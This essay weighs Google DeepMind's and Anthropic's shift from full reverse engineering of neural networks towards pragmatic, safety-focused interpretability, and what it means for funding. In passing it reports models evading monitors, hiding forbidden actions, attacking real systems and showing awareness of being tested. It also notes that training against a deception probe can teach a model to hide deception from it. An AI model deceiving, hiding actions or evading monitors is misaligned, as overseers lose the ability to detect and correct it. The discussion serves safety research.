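Activations are vulnerable to the same problem as written reasoning. If a developer trains a model until a deception probe stops responding, the model may become honest, or it may represent deception in a form the probe can't detect. Nanda expects models to find it difficult to evade a monitor as long as they get no feedback on whether they have fooled it. One commenter on Gao's post thinks the main reason to keep funding ambitious work is that simple detectors lose value once developers optimise against them, whereas someone who understands the cause of a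 fault might be able to correct it directly.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

The team at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was disappointed by progress on ambitious reverse engineering, including its own. Its technical reasons were that SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away, networks compensate for disabled parts, and important behaviour now involves long reasoning and repeated tool use. It also saw no sign that designs that are interpretable from the start would become efficient enough for leading models.

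Another of the team's reasons is that models now show behaviour that earlier ones didn't, such as awareness of being tested, so researchers can study real examples instead of imagining future ones. The team also wants its work to produce benefits within about ten years, and especially values results in the next two to five. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

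The team answers the question "Aren't you just giving up?" with "Maybe?" It accepts that it has given up on complete reverse engineering, but not on making AI safe, which it thinks doesn't require complete understanding. It still sees reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and would judge it by its results on practical tasks.

A reader objected that this way of choosing projects would prevent the most important discoveries. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. The team had partly anticipated this objection. It grants that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, wants some of the field to pursue it, and says its members disagree about how much to do. But it thinks the next researcher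 to join the field will usually do more good on a practical problem, because curiosity already draws so many people to basic science.

### Why Anthropic's team followed a year later

Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially changed its priorities over the previous year. The team had mainly tried to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new research into how models think and generalise.

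Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work now needs. Besides the decline in readable reasoning, Lindsey notes that Claude and other models have attacked real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Anthropic also wants to catch such behaviour as it happens and predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

### Do these moves concede the critique?

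The weak record largely justifies moving effort away from the original goal of explaining whole models from their smallest parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that researchers should stop expecting to achieve this, and two of the teams that had tried hardest have moved their main effort elsewhere. The Google DeepMind team also agrees that safety work can succeed without a deep understanding of the mechanism.

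The teams reached a different conclusion about funding, and neither called for fewer people to study models' internals. They kept their researchers and gave them other problems, which Anthropic says it did because safety work increasingly needs them. If the aim of cutting funds was to move specialists out of an unproductive programme, the teams did much of that without the cuts. The change of direction responds to the critique but is not evidence against it, because the new work still has to beat simpler methods.

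A funder also shouldn't count the two announcements as two further failures in the field's record. The Google DeepMind team based its decision partly on the same SAE results that critics had already cited, so a funder who has lowered their estimate of the field's chances because of those results shouldn't lower it again because the team found them disappointing. The announcements also aren't fully independent. Lindsey commented on a draft of the Google DeepMind article, which describes his approach as fairly similar to the team's own. The companies have unpublished results, so their judgement adds something to the public evidence, but they also have products to release and incidents to explain, which gives them a reason to favour work that is useful soon.

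Their departure has made the case for moving the next researcher out of ambitious interpretability weaker than it was when Hendrycks and Hiscott argued for it. With fewer people trying to understand networks completely, each one who continues is less likely to be duplicating someone else's work. When Gao wrote in December 2025, a commenter welcomed OpenAI and Google DeepMind pursuing complementary approaches. A year later, Anthropic had also shifted towards the practical side.
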